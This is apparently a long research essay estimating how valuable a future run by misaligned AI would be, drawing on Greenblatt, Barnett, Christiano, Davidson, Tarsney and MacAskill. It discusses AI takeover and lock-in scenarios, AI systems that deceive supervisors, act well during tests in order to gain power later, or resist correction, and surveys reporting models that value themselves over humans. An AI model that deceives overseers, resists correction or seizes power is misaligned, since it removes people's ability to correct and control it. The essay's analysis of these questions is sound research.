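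A human-run future would probably also contain suffering, so preventing human extinction could have the uncomfortable result of increasing suffering. Suppose a human-run future would contain 10 units of suffering, an AI-run future 50 and an empty universe none. Making an AI takeover one percentage point less likely would then prevent 0.4 units on average, but making an extinction-causing asteroid strike one point less likely would add 0.1 units, because humanity would be more likely to survive and settle space.

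Even so, suffering-focused altruists have good reasons not to make extinction more likely. They may be wrong about how to weigh suffering against happiness, and nearly everyone else wants humanity to continue. Many of them also accept duties to respect other people's lives and plans, whatever the effect on total suffering. They can usually do more by working to reduce suffering in the future, which people with other moral views also want.

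Some people argue that we should prevent extinction to keep our options open. If our descendants turn out to be wise, they can decide whether settling space is worth the suffering it might cause. But wise and compassionate descendants would probably avoid the worst outcomes anyway. Most of the danger comes from futures in which such people never get control, and keeping humanity alive doesn't make those futures any better.

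### Alignment that almost works

Alignment research could increase the suffering caused by an AI takeover, because it can produce systems that have almost the right goals. Some of these could be worse than systems whose goals have nothing to do with us. An AI that wants paperclips might create vast numbers of minds that suffer, but only as many as were useful for making paperclips. An AI that tries to create as many happy minds as possible, but has a faulty idea of happiness, might fill galaxies with minds that suffer.

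Coming close to a good outcome could be dangerous in other ways. Developers who hate some group of people might successfully give an AI their own values. Others might permanently commit an AI to a definition of suffering that excludes simple digital minds. Or an AI with good values might meet a hostile one, which could threaten to create suffering because the first AI wants to prevent it.

Suppose that an aligned AI would cause 1 unit of suffering, an indifferent one 50, and one with almost the right goals 200. Research could then raise the chance of success and still make things worse:

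| Research | Aligned | Almost aligned | Indifferent | Average suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further research | 10% | 5% | 85% | 52.6 |
| Research that also makes near misses more likely | 30% | 15% | 55% | 57.8 |
| Research that keeps near misses rare | 30% | 5% | 65% | 42.8 |

These figures are invented, and near misses may on average be no worse than indifferent systems. Still, someone who puts suffering first should ask how a method is likely to fail as well as how often it works. This favours systems that let people correct them, because they leave more time to notice mistakes. It also favours research on how AI systems can bargain without making threats, and counts against giving an early system a complete and permanent set of human values. People who mainly hope for a very good future have reason to support much of the same work, though they might accept a higher chance of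 a near miss for a higher chance of success.

### How the public judges extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how ordinary people think about extinction. They asked 2,507 participants from the British and American public and from British universities to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants then said whether the first 80 percent of deaths or the last 20 percent made the bigger difference.

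Most people thought human extinction should be prevented, but in the basic version of the question only about a quarter thought the difference between 80 percent of people dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no one dying and 80 percent dying. The proportion rose to about three-quarters when the researchers said that humanity would have a utopian future if it survived. It also rose when they asked about an animal species, or about a disaster that sterilised people without killing them. Many people may therefore value humanity's survival for its own sake, but find it hard to think about anything except the deaths when billions of people are dying.

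The study doesn't show how people would judge replacement by AI. The *AI, Morality, and Sentience* survey of 3,500 Americans in 2021 and 2023 is slightly more relevant. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2021, 69.2 percent of respondents agreed that AI may be harmful to future generations, and 50.7 percent that it may be harmful to them personally. People therefore seem more worried about future generations than about themselves. But "harmful" could mean anything from unemployment to extinction, and even someone who expected AI systems to be excellent successors could agree that AI may be harmful.

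In 2023 the survey also covered what humanity should do if a large language model developed the capacity to suffer. About 68 percent of respondents agreed that we must avoid causing it unnecessary suffering, and about 50 percent agreed that we must respect its personhood. Many people seem willing to care about artificial minds, at least in principle. This doesn't mean they would accept such minds as replacements for humanity, or put preventing AI suffering ahead of human survival.

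An experiment could distinguish these views by describing the same number of human deaths each time and varying only whether they are followed by an empty planet, a happy AI civilisation or a miserable one. Participants who care only about the deaths should judge all three outcomes equally bad. If participants judged the happy civilisation much less bad than the empty planet, that would be evidence that they care about successors as well as humans.

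## How valuable a future run by misaligned AI would be

Anyone who judges an AI takeover by what follows it has to estimate *r*, but few people have tried. Greenblatt once said he had spent about one working day on the question. He guessed that all the people whose judgement he would consider deferring to had together spent less than three years of full-time work on it.

### An AI's welfare and an AI's wishes

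Christiano's 2018 essay on good successors separates two properties an AI might have. It might be a *moral patient*, a being whose life can go well or badly in a way that others ought to care about. It might also have preferences that make the world better when they are satisfied. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary on the essay, calls an AI with such preferences morally desirable. A sadist can suffer, so he is a moral patient, but nobody should want him to run the universe. An unconscious AI devoted to people's happiness would be morally desirable without being a moral patient.

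Christiano thinks that what an AI wants matters much more for the long-run future than how it feels. Its preferences determine what happens to all the other stars and galaxies, whereas its own experiences might occupy very little of them. He also doubts that we would get much value by luck. Even if an AI wants many objects of some kind and those objects turn out to be conscious, he expects little value from them, because nobody is trying to make their lives good.

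He worries that compassionate people will confuse the two properties. They may start by arguing that we should care about the welfare of AI systems and end up arguing that we should be happy with whatever those systems choose to do. Developers will be able to make AI that looks sympathetic, perhaps even better than humans at seeming human. Anyone who objected to giving it power might then look like a monster.

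A utilitarian may still give more weight to how the AI systems feel. Suppose they spend 1 percent of their resources on running themselves and the rest on projects with no value, while humans would have spent everything on good lives. If the AI systems' own lives are just as good per unit of resources, *r* is 0.01. But the AI systems might be a civilisation of trillions of minds rather than one vast planner. If they spent 60 percent of their resources on running themselves, *r* would be 0.6, even if their projects still had no value. One commenter on Christiano's essay suggested that the future might belong to artificial life with messy, inconsistent preferences and valuable experiences.

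### Would the AI systems count morally?

Barnett thinks that misaligned AI systems would probably be conscious. Many people believe that humans and octopuses are both conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in such different nervous systems, it is unlikely to be a rare accident. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information. According to global workspace theory, for example, we are conscious of information that the brain makes available to many of its parts at once, and a computer could do something similar.

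The octopus is weaker evidence about AI than about animals, because octopuses and humans both evolved to keep a body alive in a dangerous world. Barnett's argument is strongest for AI systems that developers train under similar constraints. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that efficient thought doesn't need consciousness, and they could accept everything Barnett says about octopuses without changing their view of AI.

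Doubt about consciousness lowers *r* less than one might expect. If misaligned AI systems have a 70 percent chance of being conscious and would produce as much value as humans if they were, *r* is 0.7. Barnett adds that they might be more conscious than we are, or have more efficient minds. If conscious systems produced one and a half times as much well-being as humans, the same 70 percent chance would make *r* 1.05. He also points out that aligned and misaligned systems would probably have similar early training, so if one kind couldn't be conscious, the other probably couldn't either. A human-run future full of unconscious machines would then lose value too. But humans could create other minds that they knew to be conscious, while an AI that didn't care about consciousness would have no reason to.

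Some philosophers think a being can deserve moral consideration without being conscious. *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems*, a summary of an interview with the researcher, places him near views on which having desires, preferences or interests can be enough. An AI that could plan and carry out a takeover would very likely have preferences in some sense, so these views make it easier for *r* to be high. But if one AI controls a galaxy and gets exactly what it wants, that could count as one satisfied preference or as an astronomical amount of satisfaction. A preference utilitarian has to decide which before assigning any value to *r*.

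### By-products and deliberate value

Barnett expects that if humans stay in control, they will mostly use their wealth to make themselves and their families comfortable. He infers that whether their AI workers were conscious would depend largely on economics. There would be many conscious workers if they did some jobs more cheaply than unconscious ones, and few otherwise. Misaligned AI systems would also need work done and would face similar costs. If we count only the consciousness that arises as a by-product of this work, the two futures might therefore contain about equal amounts, and *r* would be close to 1.

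Greenblatt thinks nearly all future value will come from agents who set out to create it. He expects only a tiny fraction of computing power to go towards economic production, and only part of that production to involve minds that matter morally. Even those minds would exist to do a job, whereas someone who wanted to create good lives could design every detail of a mind for that purpose.

The dispute depends partly on how much better the deliberately created lives would be. Suppose 99 percent of computing power goes to ordinary production and 1 percent to creating good lives. If creating good lives produces ten times as much value per unit of computing, that 1 percent accounts for about 9 percent of the total value. If it produces a thousand times as much, the 1 percent accounts for 91 percent. An AI civilisation with the same economy but no interest in creating good lives would have an *r*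 of 0.91 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

When Greenblatt pressed him, Barnett said he had worded this part of his argument badly. He finds it plausible that working AI minds will be the main source of value, but he doesn't want his case to depend on it. His main claim is that consumption, by humans or AI systems, has value because it satisfies preferences, whatever the motive. If an AI selfishly gives itself an intensely happy experience, a utilitarian should count this as much as if it had given the experience to someone else.

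That is true of any one experience, but selfish people have little reason to create more people. There will be around 10¹⁰ humans when advanced AI arrives, while Bostrom estimates that the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated minds at a time. To match a supercluster full of happy minds, each human would have to be as happy as 10²⁸ of those minds combined. Greenblatt concedes that selfish AI systems are harder to assess, because so much depends on what counts as selfishness in a mind that can copy itself.

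He also thinks altruists wouldn't need to be a majority. For example, 10 percent of all resources might belong to people who want to create good lives, and the rest to people who compete for status. The status-seekers might want land on Earth or the coolest-looking stars, which would be scarce and expensive but use little computing power. The altruists could then buy most of the universe's computing power fairly cheaply. Fashion could instead lead status-seekers to compete over computing power, though Greenblatt thinks that unlikely.

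If he is right, it matters most whether humans or misaligned AI systems are more likely to contain such a minority. Barnett asked him for an argument that humans are. Greenblatt answered that he expects morally thoughtful humans to largely converge on views like his own, and AI systems to do so much less. He described this as a summary of his view and did not argue for it in detail. He added that two agents could both try to maximise good experiences but disagree about which ones are best. Each might then easily think the other was getting only a hundredth of the value it could from the same computer. This could make *r* as low as 0.01 even for a well-meaning AI. Such disagreement could also remove most of the value of a human-run future, unless people do converge.

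### What humans would do with the universe

A high *r* doesn't require especially good AI systems if humans would do badly. Barnett observes that people now create conscious beings mostly for other purposes, as when they breed animals for meat, and that the desire for children is becoming less common. Many people also want to leave wild habitats alone, where utilitarians would generally want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. An AI with less attachment to nature might fill protected land with data centres that ran huge numbers of happy minds. (The Earth is a minute part of what a spacefaring civilisation could use, so this example matters only if people would protect most other planets as well.)

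Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider it far from obvious that developers should align AI with human preferences, given that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both misalignment and mistreatment. Humans might therefore keep control by mistreating the AI systems that do most of the work. Such a future could be worth much less than supporters of human control imagine, which would make *r* higher.

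Greenblatt replies that today's preferences are a poor guide to what people will want after long reflection. He expects humans to become much more intelligent or get advice from AI systems that are, and he expects human preferences to change far more over the next 10 million years than over the last 2,000. He also notes that some of the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they describe as altruism, and he guesses that this will increase. He thinks humans and AI systems could both turn out to be selfish or thoughtless, so these possibilities roughly cancel out, leaving a comparison between thoughtful people and thoughtful AI systems.

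Even a moderate chance that people will reflect well can be enough to justify preventing a takeover, because a very good human future greatly raises the average value of human-run futures. Suppose that an AI-run future is worth 10 units, and that a human-run future is worth 80 if people reflect well and 4 if they don't, with both equally likely. The average human-run future is then worth 42 units, so *r* is 10 divided by 42, or 0.24. Averaging the ratios from the two cases, 0.125 and 2.5, would give about 1.3 and wrongly suggest that a takeover is an improvement.

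Reflection can also go wrong. In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano said he was scared that AI would change how people talk to one another and decide what they want. A society that reached the wrong values would be satisfied with them, and nobody outside it could point out the mistake. If a world with AI and a world without it came to different conclusions about what is good, he wouldn't know which to trust.

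In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that take moral arguments seriously and sometimes change their priorities as a result. Bentham's Bulldog expects this to be much better than locking in current values. But the proposal applies only to AI systems that are already aligned, coherent and well tested. If the proposal is right, *r* is lower for a takeover, because a takeover would deprive humans of the chance to choose such a handover.

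Barnett thinks this appeal to keeping options open is arbitrary, because waiting favours human successors over AI ones. His objection is fair against anyone who simply assumes that later humans will choose well, but weaker against Greenblatt, who gives reasons to expect that some of them will.

### Human data and alien evolution

Greenblatt would be reasonably happy to see aliens run the universe, but less happy to see AI systems do it. Barnett found this bizarre, because aliens would have learned nothing from human writing and nobody would have tried to align them with us. He compared Greenblatt to someone who prefers aliens to our own genetically engineered descendants.

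Part of Greenblatt's reason is that evolved aliens are in a similar position to us. Their values would also come from a long evolutionary history, and he puts less weight on any of his own values that depend on accidents of that history. If two civilisations are alike in the ways that matter, neither has a good reason to object to swapping places.

Christiano takes this idea further with a thought experiment in which humans simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than our own, then show its members the real world and hand over control. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its home and gain another. Christiano thinks this would be better than every civilisation accepting a 10 percent risk of extinction from its own AI. Selfish civilisations could exploit the arrangement by accepting control without ever offering it to others, so the simulators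 would first test whether their candidates would make the same offer. Christiano calls the plan insane and hopelessly impractical as a way to build AI, but he intends it to show that at least some AI systems that aren't aligned with us could be good successors.

AI developers produce minds differently. In Greenblatt's scenario, a system learns to predict mostly low-quality text for the equivalent of 100 million years. Developers then select it harshly for results, which favours systems that trick their supervisors and ruthlessly pursue reward. He counts each *token* (a word or part of a word) as one second of experience, so the largest training runs at the time, at around 100 trillion tokens, amounted to about 3 million years. He presents the scenario as somewhat worse than he expects in a typical case.

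Barnett replies that evolution and society also reward deception. If you asked people what they would do as dictator of the world, many would say one thing and do another. He doubts that AI systems have much stronger incentives to deceive than people or aliens, and he expects developers to test for the most serious kinds of deception.

Christiano thinks comparing AI systems to corporations is as accurate as comparing them to children, so we could get an automated PepsiCo maximising its strange equivalent of profit rather than robot children making strange art across the galaxies. Barnett answers that even this company might consist of minds that enjoy their work, much as people enjoy owning luxury watches.

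Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, gives another reason to expect familiar values. The world divides naturally into high-level concepts such as friendship or health, and he thinks humans and AI systems will both use them. An AI is therefore likely to care about something we can at least recognise. He admits that growing knowledge can change values drastically, but human values would drift as well. People a thousand years ago, for example, might have said that only God was good, a view few would defend now.

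Training on human data seems to bring AI values closer to ours than randomly chosen goals would be. It is less clear that it brings them closer than the values of evolved aliens would be. Aliens who raised young and lived in groups might have developed something like pain, affection and boredom, whereas an AI could learn to describe all three from human writing without having any of them.

### Published estimates

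The estimates look more alike than the arguments behind them, though they measure different things. Greenblatt thinks that AI systems that take over would probably realise 10 to 30 percent of the value of human control, compared with 50 to 90 percent for aliens. In the same exchange, Barnett set aligned AI built tomorrow at 100 percent and misaligned AI built tomorrow at 15 percent. For AI built in a hundred years, he gave 50 percent if it was aligned and 25 percent if it wasn't.

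Christiano guessed in 2018 that letting misaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover 25 percent of the value lost by building it, but he thought further reflection might move that figure down to 0 or above 90 percent. He counted an AI as a good successor only if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90 percent chance of aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, *r* for a good successor must be at least 0.9.

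| Who | Estimate | What it measures | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 10–30% | A future after AI takeover, relative to human control | 0.1–0.3 |
| Greenblatt | 50–90% | A future run by aliens, relative to human control | None for AI |
| Barnett | 15% against 100% | Misaligned and aligned AI built tomorrow, by his own values | 0.15 |
| Barnett | 25% against 50% | The same comparison for AI built in a hundred years | 0.5 |
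| Christiano, 2018 | 25% | Share of the loss from misaligned AI that its own flourishing recovers | About 0.25 if nothing else of value remains |
| Christiano to Filan | 10–20% worse | Expected loss from failure to align AI, including the chance that it doesn't happen | None without a probability |
| Christiano to Filan | Close to a 100% drop | Loss if alignment fails as badly as possible | Slightly above 0 |

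Barnett says that a utilitarian should be roughly neutral about alignment, but his 15 percent estimate reflects his own values, which give special weight to people alive today and to their relationships and communities. He expects much of that to disappear within a century, which helps explain why delay halves the value of aligned AI and *r* rises to 0.5. He also said he hadn't thought much about the exact figures.

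Christiano's guess of 10 to 20 percent is easy to misread as a claim that a takeover would leave the future 80 or 90 percent as good. When Filan asked, he confirmed that the figure already included the possibility that alignment succeeds. If *p* is the probability of failure, the expected loss is

*p* × (1 − *r*)

If *r* were 0.25, Christiano's guess would imply a probability of failure between about 13 and 27 percent. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 25 percent. If we take his value of *r* to be 0.2, the expected loss is 20 percent, the top of Christiano's range.

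None of these figures comes from a model or an experiment, and all of them come from a few people who read one another's work. Still, they show that the priority of safety depends little on expecting an AI future to be worthless. If *r* is between 0.1 and 0.3 and the horizon is a billion years, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point is still worth a delay of 7 to 9 million years.

### What trained models seem to value

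Researchers can at least ask existing AI systems what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked each model to choose one. They then repeated the questions with the order reversed, because a model might favour whichever option came first.

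They then looked for a score for each outcome that would explain the choices. In their model, an outcome's utility varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that a language model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have averages one unit apart and variances of 0.5 each, the language model should choose the better one about 84 percent of the time. If no set of scores predicts the choices well, the preferences are incoherent.

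Larger language models gave more coherent answers. One test measured how often a model preferred outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of cases, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1 percent. Mazeika and colleagues report cases in which models valued themselves over humans, despite developers' efforts to control what the models say. They also retrained a model to match the values of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in new situations.

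Coherence makes it more plausible that AI systems have values of their own, but a perfectly coherent agent could want nothing except paperclips. The finding that some models value themselves above humans is more relevant to *r*, and it should worry anyone who relies on training data to produce human-like priorities. But the researchers mostly studied stated preferences, and a model that chooses its own survival in a multiple-choice question might do nothing to protect itself.

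*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) examines this gap between utilities and behaviour. It first repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on questions about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted scores predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices set aside for testing, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and topic. So the coherence replicates, but a model's preferences in such tests don't reliably work as incentives when it acts.

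*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preferences also depend on the setting, with its ranking of countries changing according to the context in which it is deployed. Mazeika and colleagues had reported exchange rates, such as how many American lives a model treats as equal to one Japanese life, as stable properties of the model. If rankings change with the setting, we may learn little from tests about what an AI would prefer if it controlled a galaxy, because no test resembles that situation.

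Even consistently kind behaviour would be weak evidence about a system able to take over. It would have options that present models lack, and it might have learned that behaving well during tests is the best way to gain power later. Developers will probably also train it differently. Davidson described the models of January 2025 as nicer, more patient and more honest than people, which he attributed to training that rewards them for being helpful, harmless and honest. But he expected later systems to spend much more of their training on tasks that can be scored automatically, such as writing software. This could give them a drive to use resources well or to avoid anything the task doesn't require. An AI that took over with drives like these might do something almost worthless with the future, although Davidson expected the remaining training in kindness to have some effect.

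He suggests changing the practice tasks so that an AI works in a simulated company instead of solving programming problems alone. Developers could sometimes check how it treated its colleagues and customers, as well as whether its code ran.

### Which AI systems would seize power

Even if we knew the values of AI systems in general, we would still need to know which of them would take over. Suppose that nine in ten have good values and would achieve 80 percent of the value that humans would, while the tenth would achieve 5 percent. For an AI chosen at random, *r* is 0.725. Now suppose that 1 percent of the good systems and 40 percent of the bad ones would seize power if they could. Only 18 percent of the systems that seized power would be good, and *r* would fall to 0.19.

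Greenblatt relies on this effect when he says that a successful takeover is strong evidence that people failed to create the AI they wanted. Barnett doubts that the evidence is that strong, partly because he finds the word "takeover" vague. He thinks a takeover, broadly defined, is almost inevitable and not bad in itself. Greenblatt means something like a coup, in which AI systems break the law or get around the normal ways of transferring power.

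Davidson thinks an agent's willingness to seize power depends only partly on how good its aims are. An agent that judges actions purely by their results has a reason to want power whatever its aims. Developers try to prevent takeovers by making AI systems *corrigible*, so that they accept correction and shutdown, but developers might fail at this and still teach the systems good values. If 20 percent of the good systems in the example would seize power, and the figure for bad ones stayed at 40 percent, 82 percent of the systems that took over would be good and *r* would be 0.66. Much of the disagreement about *r* is therefore about whether corrigibility and good values tend to fail together.

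The same selection applies to people. Davidson mainly asks whether an AI takeover would be worse than a takeover by a person with the help of obedient AI. He expects many people who seize power to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, ruthless manipulation and a lack of empathy. He also thinks AI systems are less likely than people to be vengeful or sadistic. Once securely in power, though, a dictator might have fewer reasons to mistreat anyone.

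We are more uncertain about AI values than about human values, which is a reason to think AI takeover could be worse than human takeover. If human values average 0 on some scale with a standard deviation of 1, and AI values average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, the typical AI is better than the typical human. But if only agents below −2 seize power, the humans who do so average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6. This makes Davidson more concerned about AI takeover, but he still leans towards thinking it would be less bad than human takeover. One reason is that he thinks a human ruler is more likely to make disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats, though one who listened to AI advisers could avoid them.

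He calls his article a rough research note, and its conclusion doesn't determine *r*, because preventing an AI takeover doesn't usually mean choosing a human one. Suppose an AI takeover leads to a future worth 20, a human takeover to one worth 15, and shared human control to one worth 100. If the chance of a human takeover is 10 percent when no AI takes over, the alternative to AI takeover is worth 91.5 on average, and *r* is 0.22. If that chance is 90 percent, the average falls to 23.5 and *r* rises to 0.85.

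## Whether influence over future values lasts

Even if AI systems would run the world far worse than humans would, preventing an AI takeover might do little for the long-term future because, as Barnett points out, it may only delay the loss of human control. Estimates such as Greenblatt's compare AI control with human control, so they overstate the stakes if human control would soon have ended anyway.

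Once extinct, humanity would stay extinct without anyone's effort, but keeping a set of values dominant takes work. Later generations may drift away from those values, rivals may outgrow the people who hold them, and those people may reflect and change their minds. If changes in values lasted as reliably as extinction, it would matter much less whether a risk was pure, because billions of years would be at stake either way.

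Even if humans went extinct, another civilisation might settle our part of the universe. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill gives a more than 50 percent chance that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. Failing that, he thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. These figures leave at most about a 25 percent chance that nobody replaces us. Someone who thinks we can't predict which civilisations would be better, and so treats them all as equally good, should value preventing human extinction at about a quarter of the usual estimate. In most cases, preventing extinction would only change who runs our part of the universe, and Barnett makes the same criticism of preventing an AI takeover.

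### The washing-out hypothesis

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill discuss the worry that our effects on the far future fade over time. They look for "non-extinction attractor states", conditions other than extinction that the world tends to stay in once it reaches them.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2019), in a draft of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, states the worry more exactly. Let *S* be a state of the world that matters, such as humans being in control, and let *O*₁ and *O*₂ be two actions open to us. Our choice changes the probability of *S* at time *t* by

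|Pr(*S*ₜ | *O*₁) − Pr(*S*ₜ | *O*₂)|

An action's effects wash out if the difference it makes shrinks so fast that most of the expected benefit of choosing it comes in the near future. For example, a safety programme might raise the chance that humans are in control a century from now from 80 to 90 percent, but raise the chance a million years from now by only a billionth of a percentage point.

Some effects last easily, but nobody has any reason to care about them. Tarsney notes that if you shine a laser pointer into the sky, you can be fairly sure that in a billion years some photons will be where they would not otherwise have been.

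In the final version of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), he gives several reasons to doubt that we can do better than this. Experts who forecast politics and the economy sometimes do little better than chance, and forecasts get less accurate over longer periods. In complex systems, tiny changes can have huge effects later. It is also hard to find anyone who correctly foresaw the results of their actions centuries later, except perhaps the founders of dynasties and family fortunes. But he knows of no data set of forecasts more than a century ahead, so the direct evidence about very long periods is thin.

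A reform can have a lasting expected effect on a society's values even if those values later change unpredictably. Tarsney imagines a society whose moral values score +2 on some scale until a reform raises them to +3. The score then moves up or down one step each period, with equal probability. After a thousand periods it will typically have moved about 30 steps, so nobody looking back could tell whether the reform had happened. Yet the expected score is still one step higher than it would have been without the reform. The effect fades if something pulls every society back to the same point. If that pull closes a tenth of the remaining distance each period, only about half a percent of the reform's effect is left after 50 periods. Random drift is therefore less of a threat to lasting influence than forces that lead different societies to the same result.

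### Tarsney's model

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. A public health programme would yield about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in 1,000 years, which he treats as the start of the far future. To estimate the increase, he assumes that if everyone worked only on survival for those 1,000 years, the chance would rise by one percentage point. The money buys 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours of work available, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion. He thinks this figure is almost certainly far too pessimistic.

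The benefit lasts until the first *nullifying event*, after which it no longer matters whether civilisation survived those thousand years. A later war might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or, if civilisation had died out, a new species might have built another one. The expected value of the research is

Δ*p* × ∫ (*vₑ* + *vₛ* × *n*((*t* − *tₗ*) × *s*)) × *e*^(−λ*t*) d*t*

where the integral runs from the start of the far future until the last stars burn out, about 10¹⁴ years later, and

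- Δ*p* is the increase in the chance of survival that the money buys;
- *vₑ* is the value per year of having a civilisation on Earth, and *vₛ* is the extra value per year for each settled star;
- *n* is the number of stars within a given distance of Earth, for settlers who set out at time *tₗ* and travel at speed *s*;
- λ is the average number of nullifying events per year.

The number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, because settlers spread out in a sphere. The last factor, *e*^(−λ*t*), is the probability that no nullifying event has happened by time *t*, and it eventually shrinks faster than the number of settled stars grows. While settlers are still spreading through the Milky Way, the total is roughly proportional to 1/λ⁴. Halving λ, the rate of nullifying events, therefore makes the research about 16 times as valuable.

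In the journal edition of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the research and the health programme break even when λ is about 0.000135, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. This assumes that the average star supports 300 million people and that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light. The astronomer Martin Rees once gave humanity a 50 percent chance of surviving the next century, which implies an annual risk of about 0.7 percent. If a risk that high continued forever, the health programme would easily be the better choice. The research does far better if settlers use each star to run 10²⁵ simulated minds, Bostrom's estimate.

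Tarsney also models a humanity that never leaves Earth. With a steady population of ten billion and the same chance of success, the research would break even only if nullifying events came less often than once every 50 million years. The case for research therefore depends heavily on space settlement as well as on λ.

Tarsney says his model could also apply to efforts to improve political institutions or moral values. But besides extinction, a revolution, a later AI takeover or a change of mind could cancel a change in values. If these additional events doubled λ, the change would be worth about a sixteenth as much. In a comment on the forum post *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)*, MichaelA said the model had made him give slightly less priority to existential risks other than extinction. That is reasonable if λ stays constant, as Tarsney assumes for simplicity, but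 people who expect lock-in think λ could fall almost to zero.

### A small chance of permanence

If a change in values has a probability λ of being overturned each year, it lasts 1/λ years on average. That is 100 years if λ is 1 percent, and a million years if λ is one in a million.

For an AI takeover, λ is the sum of two rates. Humans who keep control might lose it later, at a rate *a*, and an AI-run civilisation might come to have values like ours, at a rate *b*. Either event ends the effect of preventing the takeover, so the effect lasts 1/(*a* + *b*) years on average. If both rates are 1 percent a year, the average is only 50 years.

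Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the change becomes permanent and lasts a billion years. The average duration is then at least 10 million years, even if the change would otherwise last only a century. Nearly all of this comes from the 1 percent chance of lock-in. Uncertainty about λ has a similar effect in Tarsney's model. If λ has a 99 percent chance of being 1 in 100 and a 1 percent chance of being 1 in 100,000, pandemic research is worth about 330 times as much as the health programme, even though it would be nearly worthless at the more likely rate.

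Many people distrust this kind of reasoning. According to the published abstract of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the case for longtermism is robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but on some plausible views about the world it depends on "minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs". Tarsney calls a willingness to rely on such probabilities *fanaticism*. A fanatic would give up any certain benefit, such as saving a million lives, for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough reward.

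Ignoring small probabilities isn't a good solution either. Suppose a million people could each reduce the risk of extinction by one in ten million. Together they would reduce it by ten percentage points, but if they all ignored any chance below one in a million, none of them would try.

The argument from permanence doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. A one-in-a-billion chance of lasting a billion years adds only one year to a change's expected duration. If the change would otherwise last a century, the chance of permanence adds more than that century only if it is above one in ten million. Someone who refuses to rely on probabilities that small could still take a 1 percent chance seriously. The objection to relying on small probabilities is stronger against a single donor, who has very little chance of preventing a takeover, than against a government that could cut the risk by a percentage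 point.

### How AI could make values permanent

MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match humans at most mental work.) A feature of the world becomes locked in when the range of likely long-run outcomes shrinks greatly. A locked-in feature can keep changing, as in a society bound to swing between boom and bust forever.

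His summary of their argument in the Forethought essay begins with a government or company that dominates the world and wants to keep a particular constitution forever. It could proceed in four steps:

1. Train an AI system to understand the constitution and make enforcing it its goal.
2. Let the system run the country, or build military and police robots that obey the constitution and stop anyone from making robots that don't.
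3. Store copies of the system in many places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
4. Reload the original from time to time, and use it to check that later versions still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, to interpret the United States Constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify the goals of the other's AI systems.

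Copies also let engineers correct errors. Suppose each of five stored copies independently has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted between checks, and engineers restore all of them to match the majority. The chance that three or more are corrupted at once is about one in 100,000. With nine copies, the chance that five or more are corrupted is about one in 80 million. No human institution can copy its founders' intentions so reliably. But an exact copy of a goal may still leave open questions its makers never imagined, such as what counts as a citizen once people can merge their minds.

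Rulers could last as long as their laws if they could upload their minds to computers. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who did this and filled the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. A regime might not need much surveillance, because it could design its citizens to support it. People might also give up the ability to change their minds. A religious zealot could choose to become permanently certain of their faith, and others might do something similar under social pressure.

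The usual sources of upheaval might also disappear. A civilisation that has already invented everything can't suffer a technological revolution, and one with very good forecasting should make fewer disastrous mistakes. Outsiders would be no threat to a world government, and they might pose little threat to smaller powers if star systems are far easier to defend than to attack. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that defence might be easier because the distances are enormous, targets are hard to hit across light years, and defenders can put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever an attacker wants.

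In that case, early claims on space could last indefinitely. If each star belongs to whoever reaches it first, whoever is most powerful when settlement begins will own most of the stars. Auctioning the stars would instead favour whoever is richest. MacAskill thinks this could happen surprisingly soon after AI greatly speeds up technology. Sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies within reach would probably take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours.

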